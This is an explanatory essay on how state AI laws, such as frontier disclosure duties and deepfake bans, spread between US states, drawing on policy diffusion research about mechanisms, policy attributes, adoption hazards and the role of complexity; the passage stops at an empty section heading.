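# Policy diffusion of AI rules: which features of a rule speed or slow its adoption

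## What does it mean for an AI rule to spread from one government to another?

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another government adopts it. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly among the US states, which face many of the same problems and can watch each other deal with them. AI laws are a new case to study, because states have written them while Congress has struggled to agree on federal ones. Most explanations of which governments adopt which policies, and when, focus on features of the government, such as its size, wealth, and party in power. A smaller line of research focuses on policy attributes, which are features of the policy itself, such as how hard it is to understand or whether a government can try it out first.

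Five kinds of AI rule recur in the debate. A frontier disclosure duty, such as California's SB 53, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to publish safety frameworks and model reports and to report serious incidents. Several state laws set the threshold for these models at 10^26 computing operations in training. A high-risk AI law governs systems used in consequential decisions such as hiring, lending or housing, as much of the European Union's AI Act does. Deepfake bans prohibit certain synthetic images, audio or video of real people, typically sexual images or material meant to deceive voters. Chatbot rules put duties on companies whose software converses with the public, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. A study commission is a group that the legislature appoints to look into AI and report back, without regulating anyone.

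### Influence and coincidence

Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, uses the sociologist David Strang's definition of diffusion as any process in which earlier adoptions change the probability that those who have not yet adopted will do so. Under this definition, a policy can reach all fifty states without diffusion if each state would have adopted it anyway. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, also count a decision as diffusion when it makes adoption elsewhere less likely, as when one state's law deters neighboring states from passing their own.

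New York is a clear example of one state's AI law shaping another's. After its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a disclosure rule for frontier AI, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with the exact wording of California's weaker law. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, but California's law remained the base.

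Two states could create similar AI study commissions without the idea spreading from one to the other. Maryland's HB 956, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes it, establishes a workgroup to monitor AI regulation, private use of AI, consumer protection and the effect on decisions about government benefits. Suppose a second state sets up a similar body without looking at Maryland's, because the same products have reached its residents and its legislators feel they know too little about them. The count of adopters would rise by one, and a map of adoptions would look the same as if the second state had copied Maryland.

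Researchers often study policy adoption without measuring whether governments influenced one another. Matthews and Boehmke reviewed 79 articles from 25 years of *State Politics & Policy Quarterly*, the main journal on state politics, and found that 30 did this. One way to detect influence is to compare wording, since long passages that a bill shares with an earlier law were probably copied from it. Tuan Pham and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University have compared the text of 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, as summarized in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). But shared wording doesn't prove that one legislature influenced another, because both may have copied a model bill from an advocacy group.

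### Four mechanisms, tested on smoking rules

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguished four reasons why one government's action might lead another to act, and tested them against each other, which few had done before.

In learning, officials consider whether another government's policy worked and how it affected the politicians who passed it. In imitation, they want to resemble the other government, whatever the policy does. For example, a child who keeps away from a hot burner after watching someone get burned has learned, while one who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated. In economic competition, officials consider what residents and businesses will do if the rules differ across a boundary. Coercion occurs when a higher level of government pushes a lower one or forbids it to act.

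The test covered the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people in 2000, and followed them from 1975 to 2000. Shipan and Volden recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. For each type of rule, a city stayed in the data until it adopted one. They also controlled for population, income, education, the statewide smoking rate and many other factors, because similar cities that adopted the same rule independently would otherwise have looked as if they were influencing each other.

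| Mechanism | Measure | Effect when tested alone | Loss of strength with a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already under such a local rule | Odds of adoption up 49% for every 10 percentage points | 23% |
| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that lack the rule, relative to the city's own | Odds down 33% for a one-standard-deviation rise | 22% |
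| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city in the state has the rule | Three times as likely to adopt | 47% |
| Coercion | A state law on the same subject; a state law barring local rules | Odds down 26%; odds down 94% | None |

When one model includes all four mechanisms, the effect of imitation falls from a tripling of the odds of adoption to an increase of a little under 60%. It falls because much of what had looked like copying the big neighbor was learning from cities across the state, including that neighbor.

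The effect of imitation also fades over time. When Shipan and Volden replaced each measure with its value two years earlier, the effect of the bigger neighbor fell by almost half and barely passed a lenient statistical test, while the effects of learning and competition kept most of their strength. This fits the theory that a city that only wants to look like a leader copies a policy quickly or moves on to something else, whereas evidence about the policy stays useful and a rival's rules matter as long as they are in place.

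Larger cities learned more from other cities and imitated them less. For each additional percent of the state's population under a local rule, the odds of adoption rose by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. Imitation raised the odds by 59% in the smaller city and 34% in the larger, and its effect disappeared at about 1.2 million people. Shipan and Volden attribute these differences to the bigger and more professional governments of large cities. Coercion was effective on cities of every size.

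It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI, especially the evidence on learning. The study did not measure whether smoking rules succeeded in each city. It measured the opportunity to learn instead, on the grounds that cities seldom repealed these rules and health researchers had found them effective. Most AI laws have no comparable record. Other diffusion research also has trouble measuring learning. Gilardi reports a review of more than a hundred diffusion studies, which used geographic closeness as the indicator of learning ten times, of imitation eleven times and of competition three times.

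New York's rewrite shows how hard it can be to tell the mechanisms apart in a single case. California's law had not yet taken effect, so there were no results to learn from, although Hochul could see that another governor had signed such a law and survived politically. In a statement carried by Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she said that the act "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates a common benchmark among the leading tech states. That could be imitation of a leader or, equally, benign competition, in which a government gains by matching its neighbors because companies prefer one set of rules to two.

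States also faced possible coercion from the federal government. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. If it succeeded, the result would be preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Federal pressure can also speed adoption. The Center for the Study of Federalism's entry on policy diffusion gives the example of the drinking age, which the federal government got states to raise to 21 by attaching highway money to it. Gilardi leaves coercion off his list of basic mechanisms and notes that federal influence does not entirely fit the definition of diffusion, because it does not come from one of the governments among which the policy is spreading.

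### Five attributes, as the adopter sees them

None of the four mechanisms covers a rule's content. To study content, political scientists borrowed from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who collected studies of how new ideas spread among farmers, doctors, households and villages. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), he named five attributes that help explain why some innovations spread faster than others.

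Relative advantage is the degree to which an innovation seems better than what it would replace. Before New York passed the RAISE Act, frontier developers did not have to tell the state about serious incidents. The act requires them to report one within 72 hours. Legislators will see a large advantage in this requirement if they think such incidents are likely, but little beyond added paperwork if they trust companies to report voluntarily.

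Compatibility is how well something fits existing values, past experience and needs. For a law, that includes how well it fits with other laws. When Hochul signed RAISE, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California's law as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". The same duties in unfamiliar wording would have been less compatible, at least for the companies that had to follow both laws.

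Complexity is how difficult an innovation is to understand and use, and it is the only one of the five that slows adoption as it increases. Legislators writing a high-risk AI law have to decide which decisions are consequential, how large a part the software must play in them, and whether the firm that built the system or the employer that bought it is responsible for the result. A ban on sexual deepfakes also involves debatable definitions, but far fewer.

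Trialability is the degree to which someone can try an innovation on a limited basis. Every Iowa farmer in a 1943 study of hybrid seed corn had planted the seed on part of his land before committing the rest. A legislature could similarly test a chatbot rule by applying it only to state agencies at first, or by letting it expire after two years unless renewed.

Observability is how visible the results are to others. Rogers's example was solar panels, which neighbors can see on the roof; the typical Californian owner in one survey had shown them to about six people. With a frontier disclosure duty, another state can read the safety frameworks that companies publish and follow any lawsuit. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.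 Other states would not be able to observe an accident that the law prevented.

All five attributes are perceptions. Rogers argued that an innovation's "objective" advantage matters much less than whether the person deciding on it sees an advantage. *A diffusion of innovations measurement scale*, which turns the theory into a questionnaire, also treats the attributes as the adopter's perceptions. The same rule can therefore seem more complex to some people than to others. A state with a large legislative staff and an experienced technology regulator may find a bill manageable when a part-time legislature does not, and within one state the governor, the sponsor and the industry lobby may all see it differently. A researcher who scores a law's complexity from its text is assuming that the officials who voted on it would have scored it about the same.

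Rogers' cases also differ from legislation in who makes the decision. A farmer could decide alone which seed corn to plant. El Malouf and Bahemia (2023), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, separate such optional decisions from collective decisions, which a group makes by consensus, and authority decisions, which a few powerful people make for the rest. Passing a statute combines the last two, and a bill that most members find simple and useful can still fail in committee.

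Adopters also change what they take. Rogers admits that in 1954 he interviewed an Iowa farmer who described his own peculiar ways of using a weed spray, but recorded him only as an "adopter". He later called such changes re-invention (usually spelled "reinvention" in the policy literature), and New York changed California's text in this way. Re-invention may help a policy spread. *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, Medina and colleagues, 2005) reports that innovations spread faster when they are easy to re-invent.

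### Measuring speed

Researchers usually measure the speed of adoption by the adoption hazard, the chance that a government that has not yet adopted a policy will do so in a given period, normally a year. In the smoking data, the hazard averaged about 1.5% per city per year for each type of rule. A 49% rise in the odds would therefore raise a city's yearly chance of adoption from 1.5% to about 2.2%.

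Small differences in the yearly hazard of adoption add up over several years. If 50 states each have a constant hazard of 10% a year, on average five adopt in the first year and four or five of the remaining 45 adopt in the second. The expected number of adopters after *t* years is 50 × (1 − 0.9^*t*), or about 20 after five years. With a hazard of 5%, it is about 11. So if a simpler version of a bill doubled the hazard from 5% to 10%, about nine more states would have adopted it after five years.

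If the hazard is constant, the adoption curve is steepest at the start and flattens as fewer states remain. Real adoptions more often follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. A hazard that rises as more states adopt can produce this shape. If the hazard among 50 states starts at 2% and rises by 0.6 percentage points for every 1% of states that have adopted, about one state adopts in the first year, five in the fifth, nearly eight in each of the seventh and eighth, and four in the tenth, when few are left. Diffusion researchers call the point at which adoption begins to sustain itself critical mass. Rogers' labels for adopters come from the same S-curve. Among 50 states, they correspond to roughly one innovator, seven early adopters, 17 states each in the early and late majorities, and eight laggards.

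The smoking rules followed this pattern, with few adoptions early and late and many in the middle. But an S-curve alone is poor evidence of diffusion. Deepfakes might become a nuisance in a few states one year, in most states over the next three, and in the rest after that. If every legislature responded only to complaints from its own voters, the adoptions would still form an S-curve.

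## How do researchers measure a rule's features and the speed of its adoption?

Most studies of adoption hazards use event history analysis, a family of techniques that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought the method to political science in 1990, in a study of state lotteries. Mallinson and Jansa (2025) recount in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* that earlier researchers had examined either conditions inside a state or the influence of other states, but rarely both. Berry and Berry used event history analysis to study the two together.

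The method gives each state one record per year, starting in the year the first state adopted the policy, which for lotteries was 1964. Each record shows whether the state adopted a lottery that year, along with facts that might have influenced it, such as the health of its budget and the share of its neighbors that already had a lottery. Maryland, which adopted in 1973, has nine records marked 0, a tenth marked 1, and none after that. A state that still had no lottery when the study ended in 1986 has 23 records, all marked 0. The researcher then estimates how much each fact raises or lowers the chance that a state adopts a lottery in a given year. Berry and Berry found that neighbors' lotteries, poor state finances and electoral politics all helped predict adoption.

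Shipan and Volden (2012), in *Policy Diffusion*, complain that researchers too often record only whether a state adopted a policy (1) or not (0), although some versions are more comprehensive than others and some come with little enforcement. In one alternative, each record covers a pair of states and is coded 1 when one state's policy moves toward the other's. New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act to match California's law would count as a 1, while the standard method would record only that both states had adopted a frontier law.

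Neither version can show whether a policy's features affect its adoption if the study covers only one policy. In the lottery data, complexity would have the same value in every record because every state was considering a lottery. Estimating the effect of complexity requires data on many policies, some complicated and some simple. Large collections of adoption dates have existed only since about 2010. *Building a Better Speed Trap* (Mallinson 2016) gives a practical reason to use them to study policy features: simplifying a bill is far easier than making a state's legislature more professional.

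### Experts rate 27 crime laws

*The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (Makse and Volden, 2011) applies Rogers' five attributes to 27 criminal justice policies in the US states between 1973 and 2002, using a survey in which experts rated each policy on all five. Among these policies, Shipan and Volden describe new state standards for prosecuting organized crime as complex and lowering the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.10% to 0.08% as simple. They describe extending theft laws to cover stolen credit cards as compatible with earlier practice, and "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders, as a sharp break with it.

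All five attributes predicted adoption, in the directions Rogers' theory implies. States adopted complex policies more slowly and compatible ones more quickly. They were also quicker to adopt policies that had a clear advantage over existing law, could be tried out in a limited way, or had effects that other states could easily see.

The attributes also affected how much states learned from one another. Policies whose effects were hard to observe were half as likely to spread through learning as those whose effects were highly visible. For the most complex policies, learning was about half as strong, perhaps because one state's experience with a complicated law is a poor guide to how it would work elsewhere. Makse and Volden found no learning from other states among policies that a state could easily try and then abandon. Shipan and Volden presume that a state's own trial replaced evidence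 from elsewhere. If so, trialability speeds adoption while weakening one of the main ways states influence each other.

This is the most direct evidence that all five attributes matter for laws, but 27 policies is a small sample for separating their effects. The study has thousands of yearly records, since each state could have adopted each policy in any of up to 30 years. But a policy's complexity rating is the same in all its records, so the evidence on complexity is a comparison of only 27 policies. The attributes may also be correlated. A complicated law on organized crime is probably harder to try out and observe than a new blood alcohol limit, which makes it difficult to tell which of the three attributes slowed its adoption.

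A single expert rating per policy leaves out differences in how states perceive it. An expert who knows that a law spread to 45 states may also be more likely to say it had a clear advantage. Criminal laws also differ from AI rules. They mostly bind individuals, and police and courts already exist to enforce them, while rules for AI developers fall on a few companies with the money to lobby against them and may need a regulator with new skills.

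### How bottle deposits can be both fast and slow

Researchers also need a measure of speed that works for all the policies they compare. In a study of 57 policies, Sean Nicholson-Crotty (2009) counted a policy as fast if more than half of its eventual adopters acted in the first third of the period between the first and last adoptions.

State bottle deposit laws show how the yes-or-no measure can mislead. These laws add a small charge to the price of a drink and refund it when the customer returns the bottle. Eleven states adopted one, the first in 1971, the tenth by 1986 and the last in 2002. The measure counts the policy as fast because most of the 11 acted in the first third of that 31-year period, but it leaves out the 39 states that never adopted one. A single late adopter can also make a policy look faster by lengthening the period. Without the 2002 law, the period would have ended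 by 1986 and its first third by about 1976, which would have left much less time for a majority to act.

Mallinson replaced this measure with a continuous one that takes account of states that have not adopted. For each of 172 policies, he fitted a curve called a Weibull distribution to the adoption dates. Under this distribution, the share of states still without the policy after *t* years is

exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*p*)

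where *λ* is the time it takes for about 63% of states to adopt, and *p* determines whether the hazard rises over time (*p* above 1), falls (*p* below 1) or stays constant (*p* equal to 1). The model has no other predictors, so its estimate of scale is close to an average adoption time, adjusted for states that have not adopted. Mallinson then reversed and rescaled the estimates so that they run from 0 for the slowest policy to 1 for the fastest.

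A rough calculation that assumes a constant hazard shows why the non-adopters matter so much. By 2002, 39 states had gone 31 years without passing a bottle deposit law, a total of 1,209 state-years. The 11 adopters add perhaps another hundred. Eleven adoptions in about 1,300 state-years is a hazard of less than 1% a year, or an average wait of almost 120 years. Bottle deposits are the slowest policy on Mallinson's scale. The fastest is old age assistance, which all 48 states of the time had adopted within three years of the Social Security Act of 1935. Early voting is also among the slowest. Hawaii and Idaho adopted it in 1970, no other state followed until the 1990s, and only 16 had it when the data collection ended.

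Standard survival models assume that every state will eventually adopt a law, so they treat a refusal as a very long delay. They can therefore give an average wait of 120 years for a law that most states may never adopt. Mallinson and Jansa suggest that diffusion researchers make more use of "cure" models, which separately estimate the chance that a state will never adopt. The name comes from medicine, where some patients recover and are no longer at risk.

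The new measure also let researchers compare periods and subjects. Policies that began to spread after 1965 did so faster and faster, as the political scientist Jack Walker had predicted around 1970. He expected professional associations to bring officials from different states into closer contact. Civil rights and fiscal policies spread more slowly than average. The trend over time complicates any comparison between AI laws and older policies, because a rule from the 2020s might spread faster than one from the 1970s regardless of its features.

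### From coefficients to years

Mallinson next asked which features of a policy go with faster adoption. He used an accelerated failure time model, which predicts the logarithm of the time a state takes to adopt a policy. A coefficient *b* therefore multiplies that time by *e*^*b*, so a positive coefficient means slower adoption. The table converts his main estimates into multiples of adoption time, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

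| Predictor | Coefficient (standard error) | Adoption time multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex policy, at zero public salience | 0.26 (0.18) | 1.30 | 0.91 to 1.85 |
| Federal financial incentive | −0.50 (0.17) | 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.85 |
| Part of a cluster of health insurance rules | −1.41 (0.12) | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| One percentage point more of *New York Times* coverage for the topic | −0.07 (0.02) | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.96 |

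The best estimate is that a complex policy takes 1.3 times as long to adopt as a simple one, but the interval includes no effect and even slightly faster adoption. This means the yearly chance of adoption, or hazard, is about 20% lower for a complex policy. If a simple policy had a constant hazard of 10%, about 20 of 50 states would adopt it within five years. A complex version would have a hazard of about 8% and reach 17 states, or 13 to 22 across the interval. When Mallinson tried three other assumptions about how the hazard changes over time, the coefficient for complexity rose slightly, to between 0.31 and 0.32, and passed a lenient statistical test in two of the three.

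The estimate for complexity applies only when public salience is zero, that is, when nobody in Gallup's polls names the topic as the country's most important problem. As salience rises, the estimated effect of complexity shrinks, reaching zero at a salience of 0.065. Unexpectedly, states adopted simple policies more slowly when the public cared more about the topic, even though newspaper coverage was associated with faster adoption. Mallinson suggests that legislators may take more time over policies that matter to the public.

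Federal money has a clearer effect. States took about 0.6 times as long to adopt a policy when a federal incentive was available, and the whole interval around that estimate is below 1. Congress may prefer to fund policies that many states already want, which could explain part of the difference.

The largest effect in the table, that of bundling, has the weakest evidence. Mallinson wanted to know whether related policies spread faster together, and found one clear cluster of four health insurance rules that all began to spread in 1990. Of the 47 states that adopted at least one of them, 19 adopted all four in the same year. But with only one cluster in the data, we can't separate the effect of bundling from anything else that made states eager to regulate health insurance in the 1990s.

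### Complexity by subject area

Mallinson followed an existing convention and classified policies as complex or simple by subject, rather than asking experts to rate each one. He counted policies on energy, environmental pollution, health care, taxation, trade and fiscal regulation as complex, and all others as simple. Of his 172 policies, 46 were complex.

This works well for large samples, but it puts some policies in the wrong group. Shipan and Volden give new standards for prosecuting organized crime as an example of a complex policy, but here they count as simple because crime is not on the list. A bottle deposit law would count as complex if a researcher filed it under environmental pollution, although shoppers can easily understand it. Random mistakes like these tend to hide a real difference between the groups, because each contains some policies that belong in the other. Mallinson's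 uncertain estimate for complexity is therefore weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter.

The convention does not help with AI laws because technology is not on the list. A law on high-risk AI with dozens of definitions would get the same score as a one-page rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves.

Mallinson considers surveys the most accurate way to measure subjective attributes, but they take a lot of work. A newer approach is to analyze the wording of the policies themselves. In 2024 the University of Edinburgh Business School described a study that uses the text of corporate sustainability policies to explain why some spread around the world and others don't. A computer can score thousands of laws this way. However, length and vocabulary measure complexity only indirectly, and a short law that leaves hard decisions to an agency may be more difficult to carry out than a long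 one that settles them.

### Policies that never spread

Researchers assembled these collections largely from policies that someone had already chosen to study, so none is a random sample of state policies. For this reason, Mallinson's data contain a disproportionate number of criminal justice policies. When he excluded them, most of his results held, but the interaction between complexity and public salience did not.

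Boehmke, Brockway, Desmarais and colleagues (2020), in *SPID*, have since published the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database, a much larger collection of 728 policies. The bigger sample has not removed the problem. Menon and Mallinson (2022), in *Policy Diffusion Speed*, used the database to retest how complexity and salience combine, and the results differed substantially between the older datasets that SPID draws on. The basic results stayed the same when they reweighted the policies to resemble a hypothetical population of all state policies, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows what the real population looks like.

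Policies that failed to spread are especially scarce in the data. Researchers studying how policies spread naturally pick ones that did, which creates what the literature calls pro-innovation bias. Mallinson and Jansa cite work by Andrew Karch and colleagues on interstate compacts, which are formal agreements between states. Several of these gained only a few members. The Health Care Compact, a response to the Affordable Care Act, asked Congress to hand control of health care to the states. It had four members, all conservative states, when Karch's team published its findings in 2016.

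The bias matters especially for complexity. Suppose half of all complex policies stop spreading after one or two states adopt them, and the other half spread as fast as simple ones. A dataset limited to policies with at least ten adopters would leave out the first half, so complexity would seem to have no effect. The same could happen with trialability, if rules that states cannot test on a small scale tend to fail before anyone studies them.

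Research on AI laws could avoid some of this bias by starting from bills instead of statutes. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University compared 1,804 AI bills, many of which never passed. A sample like that would let researchers test whether complex bills fail more often, though it would still leave out ideas that no legislator thought worth introducing.

### Results that change as more states adopt

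Researchers also have to decide when to do a study, because later adoptions may overturn an early study's conclusions. In 2018, Lee Hannah and Daniel Mallinson found that medical marijuana laws spread between states with similar ideologies, not between neighbors. When they updated the study in 2024 with more adoptions, the ideological pattern had disappeared.

To find out how common such reversals are, Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies from the database that began to spread in 1964 or later and reached at least 42 states. For each policy, they ran an event history analysis on the data up to the fifth year in which any state adopted it. They then repeated the analysis, adding the next year with an adoption each time, until they reached the end of the record. Each run estimated the influence of neighboring states, states with similar ideologies, and factors such as income, population and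 the professionalism of the legislature.

The estimates for neighbors' influence varied widely until about 20 states had adopted, then mostly stabilized. Mallinson and Jansa had expected the results to become steadily more certain as data accumulated, but write that this "proved to be completely wrong." Neighbors' adoptions had a statistically significant effect in at least one run for only 22 of the 83 policies, and for some of those the effect gained and later lost significance.

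Lotteries were among the stable cases. The effect of neighbors became significant in the second run and stayed significant, with a coefficient of about 3 on the share of neighbors that had a lottery. For a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor with a lottery roughly doubled the odds of adoption, although the effect shrank steadily as the data extended past 1988. Berry and Berry's result held up even though only 27 states had lotteries when their study ended and 44 had them by 2013.

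For tougher shoplifting penalties, neighbors seemed to matter only in the second run, and by the end there was no sign that they did. Results were most erratic for laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials. The effect of neighbors was not significant with 30 adopters, became significant, stopped being significant at 40, and was significant again at 48. For laws against hazing, ideology appeared to matter only while there were between 16 and 19 adopters, so a researcher who published in those years would have reported an effect that studies before and after did not find.

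One cause is small samples. Mallinson and Jansa say they have reviewed manuscripts based on only eight to 12 adoptions. Another is that early adopters differ from late ones, so an early study's findings may be accurate for the states it covers but not apply to later adopters. Shipan and Volden report that competition matters more among early adopters and coercion among late ones, while learning grows stronger as evidence accumulates.

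Mallinson and Jansa did not test policy attributes, because an attribute doesn't vary within a study of one policy. Their results therefore apply to comparisons between policies only by extension. But such comparisons use the same adoption histories. Early voting would have seemed to have stopped spreading in 1985, and other policies that look slow after five years may also be about to spread quickly.

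### Three adopters

Frontier disclosure duties are at a much earlier stage of adoption than any policy in these studies. Three states have enacted them: California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in 2026. Mallinson and Jansa started their analyses only in the fifth year with an adoption, because with less data the estimates varied too much to be useful and the calculations sometimes failed.

Even the speed of adoption is uncertain. Fifty states could have passed their first frontier law in 2025, and 48 could have in 2026. Three adoptions in those 98 state-years give a hazard of about 3% a year, but with so few adoptions the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 9%. If the hazard stayed constant, the next five years would bring one or two more adopters at the low end and about 18 at the high end.

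Estimating the effect of attributes is harder still, because it requires comparing rules. With only five kinds of AI rule, researchers cannot separate the effects of five attributes, let alone those of lobbying, public attention and party alignment. They could enlarge the sample by treating each provision, such as incident reporting, published safety frameworks or whistleblower protection, as a separate policy, but legislators pass such provisions together in one bill, so their adoption histories would be nearly identical, like those of the four health insurance rules.

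Mallinson and Jansa name AI as a field that deserves study throughout the diffusion process, as long as nobody presents findings about early adopters as general laws of diffusion. The effect of a rule's complexity could differ greatly between early and later adopters. California and New York are often among the first to adopt new policies, and both have professional legislatures with large staffs. Later adopters tend to have fewer resources, so the first few adoptions could make complexity look less important than it will be for the states that have yet to decide.

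## Do complex rules spread more slowly?

Legislators can call a bill complex because its subject is technical, its text is long or intricate, it takes a lot of work to administer, or it regulates many people and companies. *The Use of Readability Metrics in Legal Text* (2024), a review of research on how hard laws are to read, also traces complexity to several sources, including a regulation's design, the methods officials use to develop it and the entities it covers.

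A rule can be complex in one of these ways and simple in another. Lowering the blood alcohol limit changes one number in the text, but the new limit applies to every driver in the state. A bottle deposit law is technically simple, but somebody has to organize the refunds among shops, distributors and recycling centers. The table gives rough judgments, not measurements, for typical versions of the five kinds of AI rule.

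| Rule | Technical subject | Intricate text | Administrative task | Regulated parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier disclosure duty | High | Medium | Medium | A few companies |
| High-risk AI law | High | High | High | Very many companies |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes | Low | Low | Low | Anyone |
| Chatbot disclosure rule | Low | Low | Medium | Many companies |
| Study commission | High | Low | Low | None |

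A frontier disclosure duty involves very technical material, but the few companies it covers already employ people who understand that material. High-risk AI laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, are complex in all four ways. Banks, hospitals, landlords and employers use software for different decisions, and one law has to work for all of them.

Readability formulas show how little the text alone can tell us about the work a law creates. Rudolf Flesch published one of the best known in 1948:

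206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier reading. The sentence "The department shall enforce this act" has six words and nine syllables, so it scores about 74, which is fairly easy. Yet complying with it could require the department to hire engineers, inspect hundreds of companies and defend itself in court. A 60-word definition would score very poorly even if every lawyer in the legislature already knew it well.

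### Reasons to hesitate and reasons to copy

Each kind of complexity could slow adoption for a different reason. When the subject is technical, legislators need expert advice, and many of the experts work for the industry that the bill would regulate. An intricate text takes legislative lawyers longer to fit into the state's existing code, and the session may last only a few months. A heavy administrative task costs money and may require a new office. A law that covers many kinds of business gives more lobbies a reason to oppose it.

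Uncertainty about a bill's effects can add to all of these. If nobody on a committee can predict what a bill will do, it is sensible to wait for another state's results, but when most states wait, there are few results to study.

Complexity could also encourage copying. Suppose a legislative lawyer needs two weeks to write a simple bill and six months to write a complex one, but only a day to copy either from another state. Copying then saves far more time on the complex bill, which matters most to a legislature with few staff. By this reasoning, complexity would delay the first state to adopt a rule, but later states could copy its text and move almost as fast as they would on a simple law.

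Legislatures with fewer resources do copy more. Hansen, Jansa and Gray, in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, compared the bill texts of 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. They used cosine similarity, which turns each bill into a list of word counts. For two lists *A* and *B*, the score is

(*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| |*B*|)

The score multiplies the two bills' counts for each word, adds up the results, and adjusts for the bills' lengths. It is 1 if both bills use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. It can miss small edits with large effects, since changing one "shall" to "may" barely moves the score but can turn a duty into an option. Less professional legislatures copied more from earlier adopters, most likely because they lacked money for staff.

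That result covers copying in general. In *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (*Journal of Public Policy*, 2020), Hansen and Jansa tested whether a policy's complexity changes it. They used text analysis on 18 policies that spread between 1983 and 2014 to measure how complex each policy was and how much each state rewrote it. They expected states to rewrite complex policies more than simple ones, and well-resourced legislatures to do the most rewriting when a policy was complex.

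The first expectation was right. Well-resourced legislatures also rewrote policies more than low-resource ones on average, but both groups rewrote complex policies at about the same rate. The difference therefore came mainly from simple policies, which low-resource legislatures tended to copy and well-resourced ones still rewrote.

So legislatures with few staff copy least in the cases where copying would save them the most work. One possible reason is that a complex law refers to particular agencies, courts and procedures, which someone has to replace before the text will work in another state. Another is that lobbyists do the rewriting. Comparing the texts shows that the wording changed, but not who changed it.

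These findings are about wording, so they don't show whether complexity slows adoption. All 18 policies spread, and a state whose staff gave up on a complicated bill would have no law to compare. New York is also an exception to the pattern, since legislators based the final RAISE Act on California's text even though the legislature is well staffed and frontier AI is a technical subject.

A later study by Jansa and a co-author found that copied laws did less to achieve their goals than laws written for the state, although a copied law was still better than none, according to Route Fifty (2022), a news site for state and local officials. If states with few staff copy simple AI rules word for word, those rules may spread quickly but work less well in the states that adopt them last.

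### When voters are paying attention

Research on speed has mostly looked at complexity together with salience. Sean Nicholson-Crotty argued in 2009 that legislators who expect a policy to win votes at the next election may adopt it without waiting to learn from other states whether it works. This is most likely when voters care about the problem and can easily understand the solution. Among the 57 policies he studied, the salient and simple ones were the most likely to spread fast.

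His measure of speed ignores the states that never adopted a policy, as it does with bottle deposits, so it could hide part of the effect of complexity. Mallinson's 2016 study included those states and found the opposite for simple policies, which spread more slowly when the public cared about the topic.

Aravind Menon and Daniel Mallinson returned to the question in *Policy Diffusion Speed*, using the much larger State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database. A simple equation helps to explain what they tested:

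speed = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × salience + *b*₂ × complexity + *b*₃ × salience × complexity

If complexity is 0 for a simple policy and 1 for a complex one, the effect of salience is *b*₁ for simple policies and *b*₁ + *b*₃ for complex ones. Menon and Mallinson found that complexity shifts the effect of salience in a negative direction. If this finding is about speed, *b*₃ is negative, so public attention speeds up complex policies less than simple ones, or slows them more. That agrees with Nicholson-Crotty's theory, because legislators can expect less credit for a law that voters don't understand.

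The gap between complex and simple policies at a given level of salience is *b*₂ + *b*₃ × salience. If *b*₃ is negative, this gap could still be positive for obscure topics and negative for prominent ones, so complex policies are not necessarily slower overall.

The results may have varied so much between the database's older collections because each covers a different mix of subjects and periods. If so, how complexity and salience interact depends partly on the policy field, and an estimate from older state policies is a poor guide to how public attention would affect a complicated AI bill.

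Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, separated two sources of speed that a single adoption rate combines. He fitted a model that marketing researchers use for new products, called the Bass model, to 81 state policies. If *M* is the number of possible adopters and *N* the number that have adopted so far, new adoptions arrive at the rate

(*a* + *bN*) × (*M* − *N*)

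Here *a* measures outside influences that reach every state at once, such as a federal mandate or a shocking event, and *b* measures contagion from one state to another. If *a* is large, many states adopt immediately and the adoption curve then flattens. If *b* is large, the curve is a steep S.

Direct federal involvement produced the first curve shape. Among policies that spread from state to state, simple policies with broad appeal had steeper curves than complex and costly regulation.

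If complexity works by weakening contagion, its effect would be almost impossible to detect from an AI law's first few adopters. Suppose that *a* is 0.02 for two rules and that each adopting state raises the others' yearly chance of adoption by 1.2 percentage points for the simple rule but only 0.6 for the complex one. After three years, about five of 50 states would have the simple rule and four the complex one. After ten years, the figures would be about 46 and 27.

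But Boushey's comparison does not isolate complexity. He compared groups of policies such as child welfare, tobacco regulation and professional licensing. Child welfare laws are usually simple, but they are also popular and prominent. Licensing rules provoke the profession they regulate while most voters ignore them, so they might spread slowly even if they were simple. AI bills present the same problem, since the most complicated ones also tend to affect the most businesses.

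### Laws written to be copied

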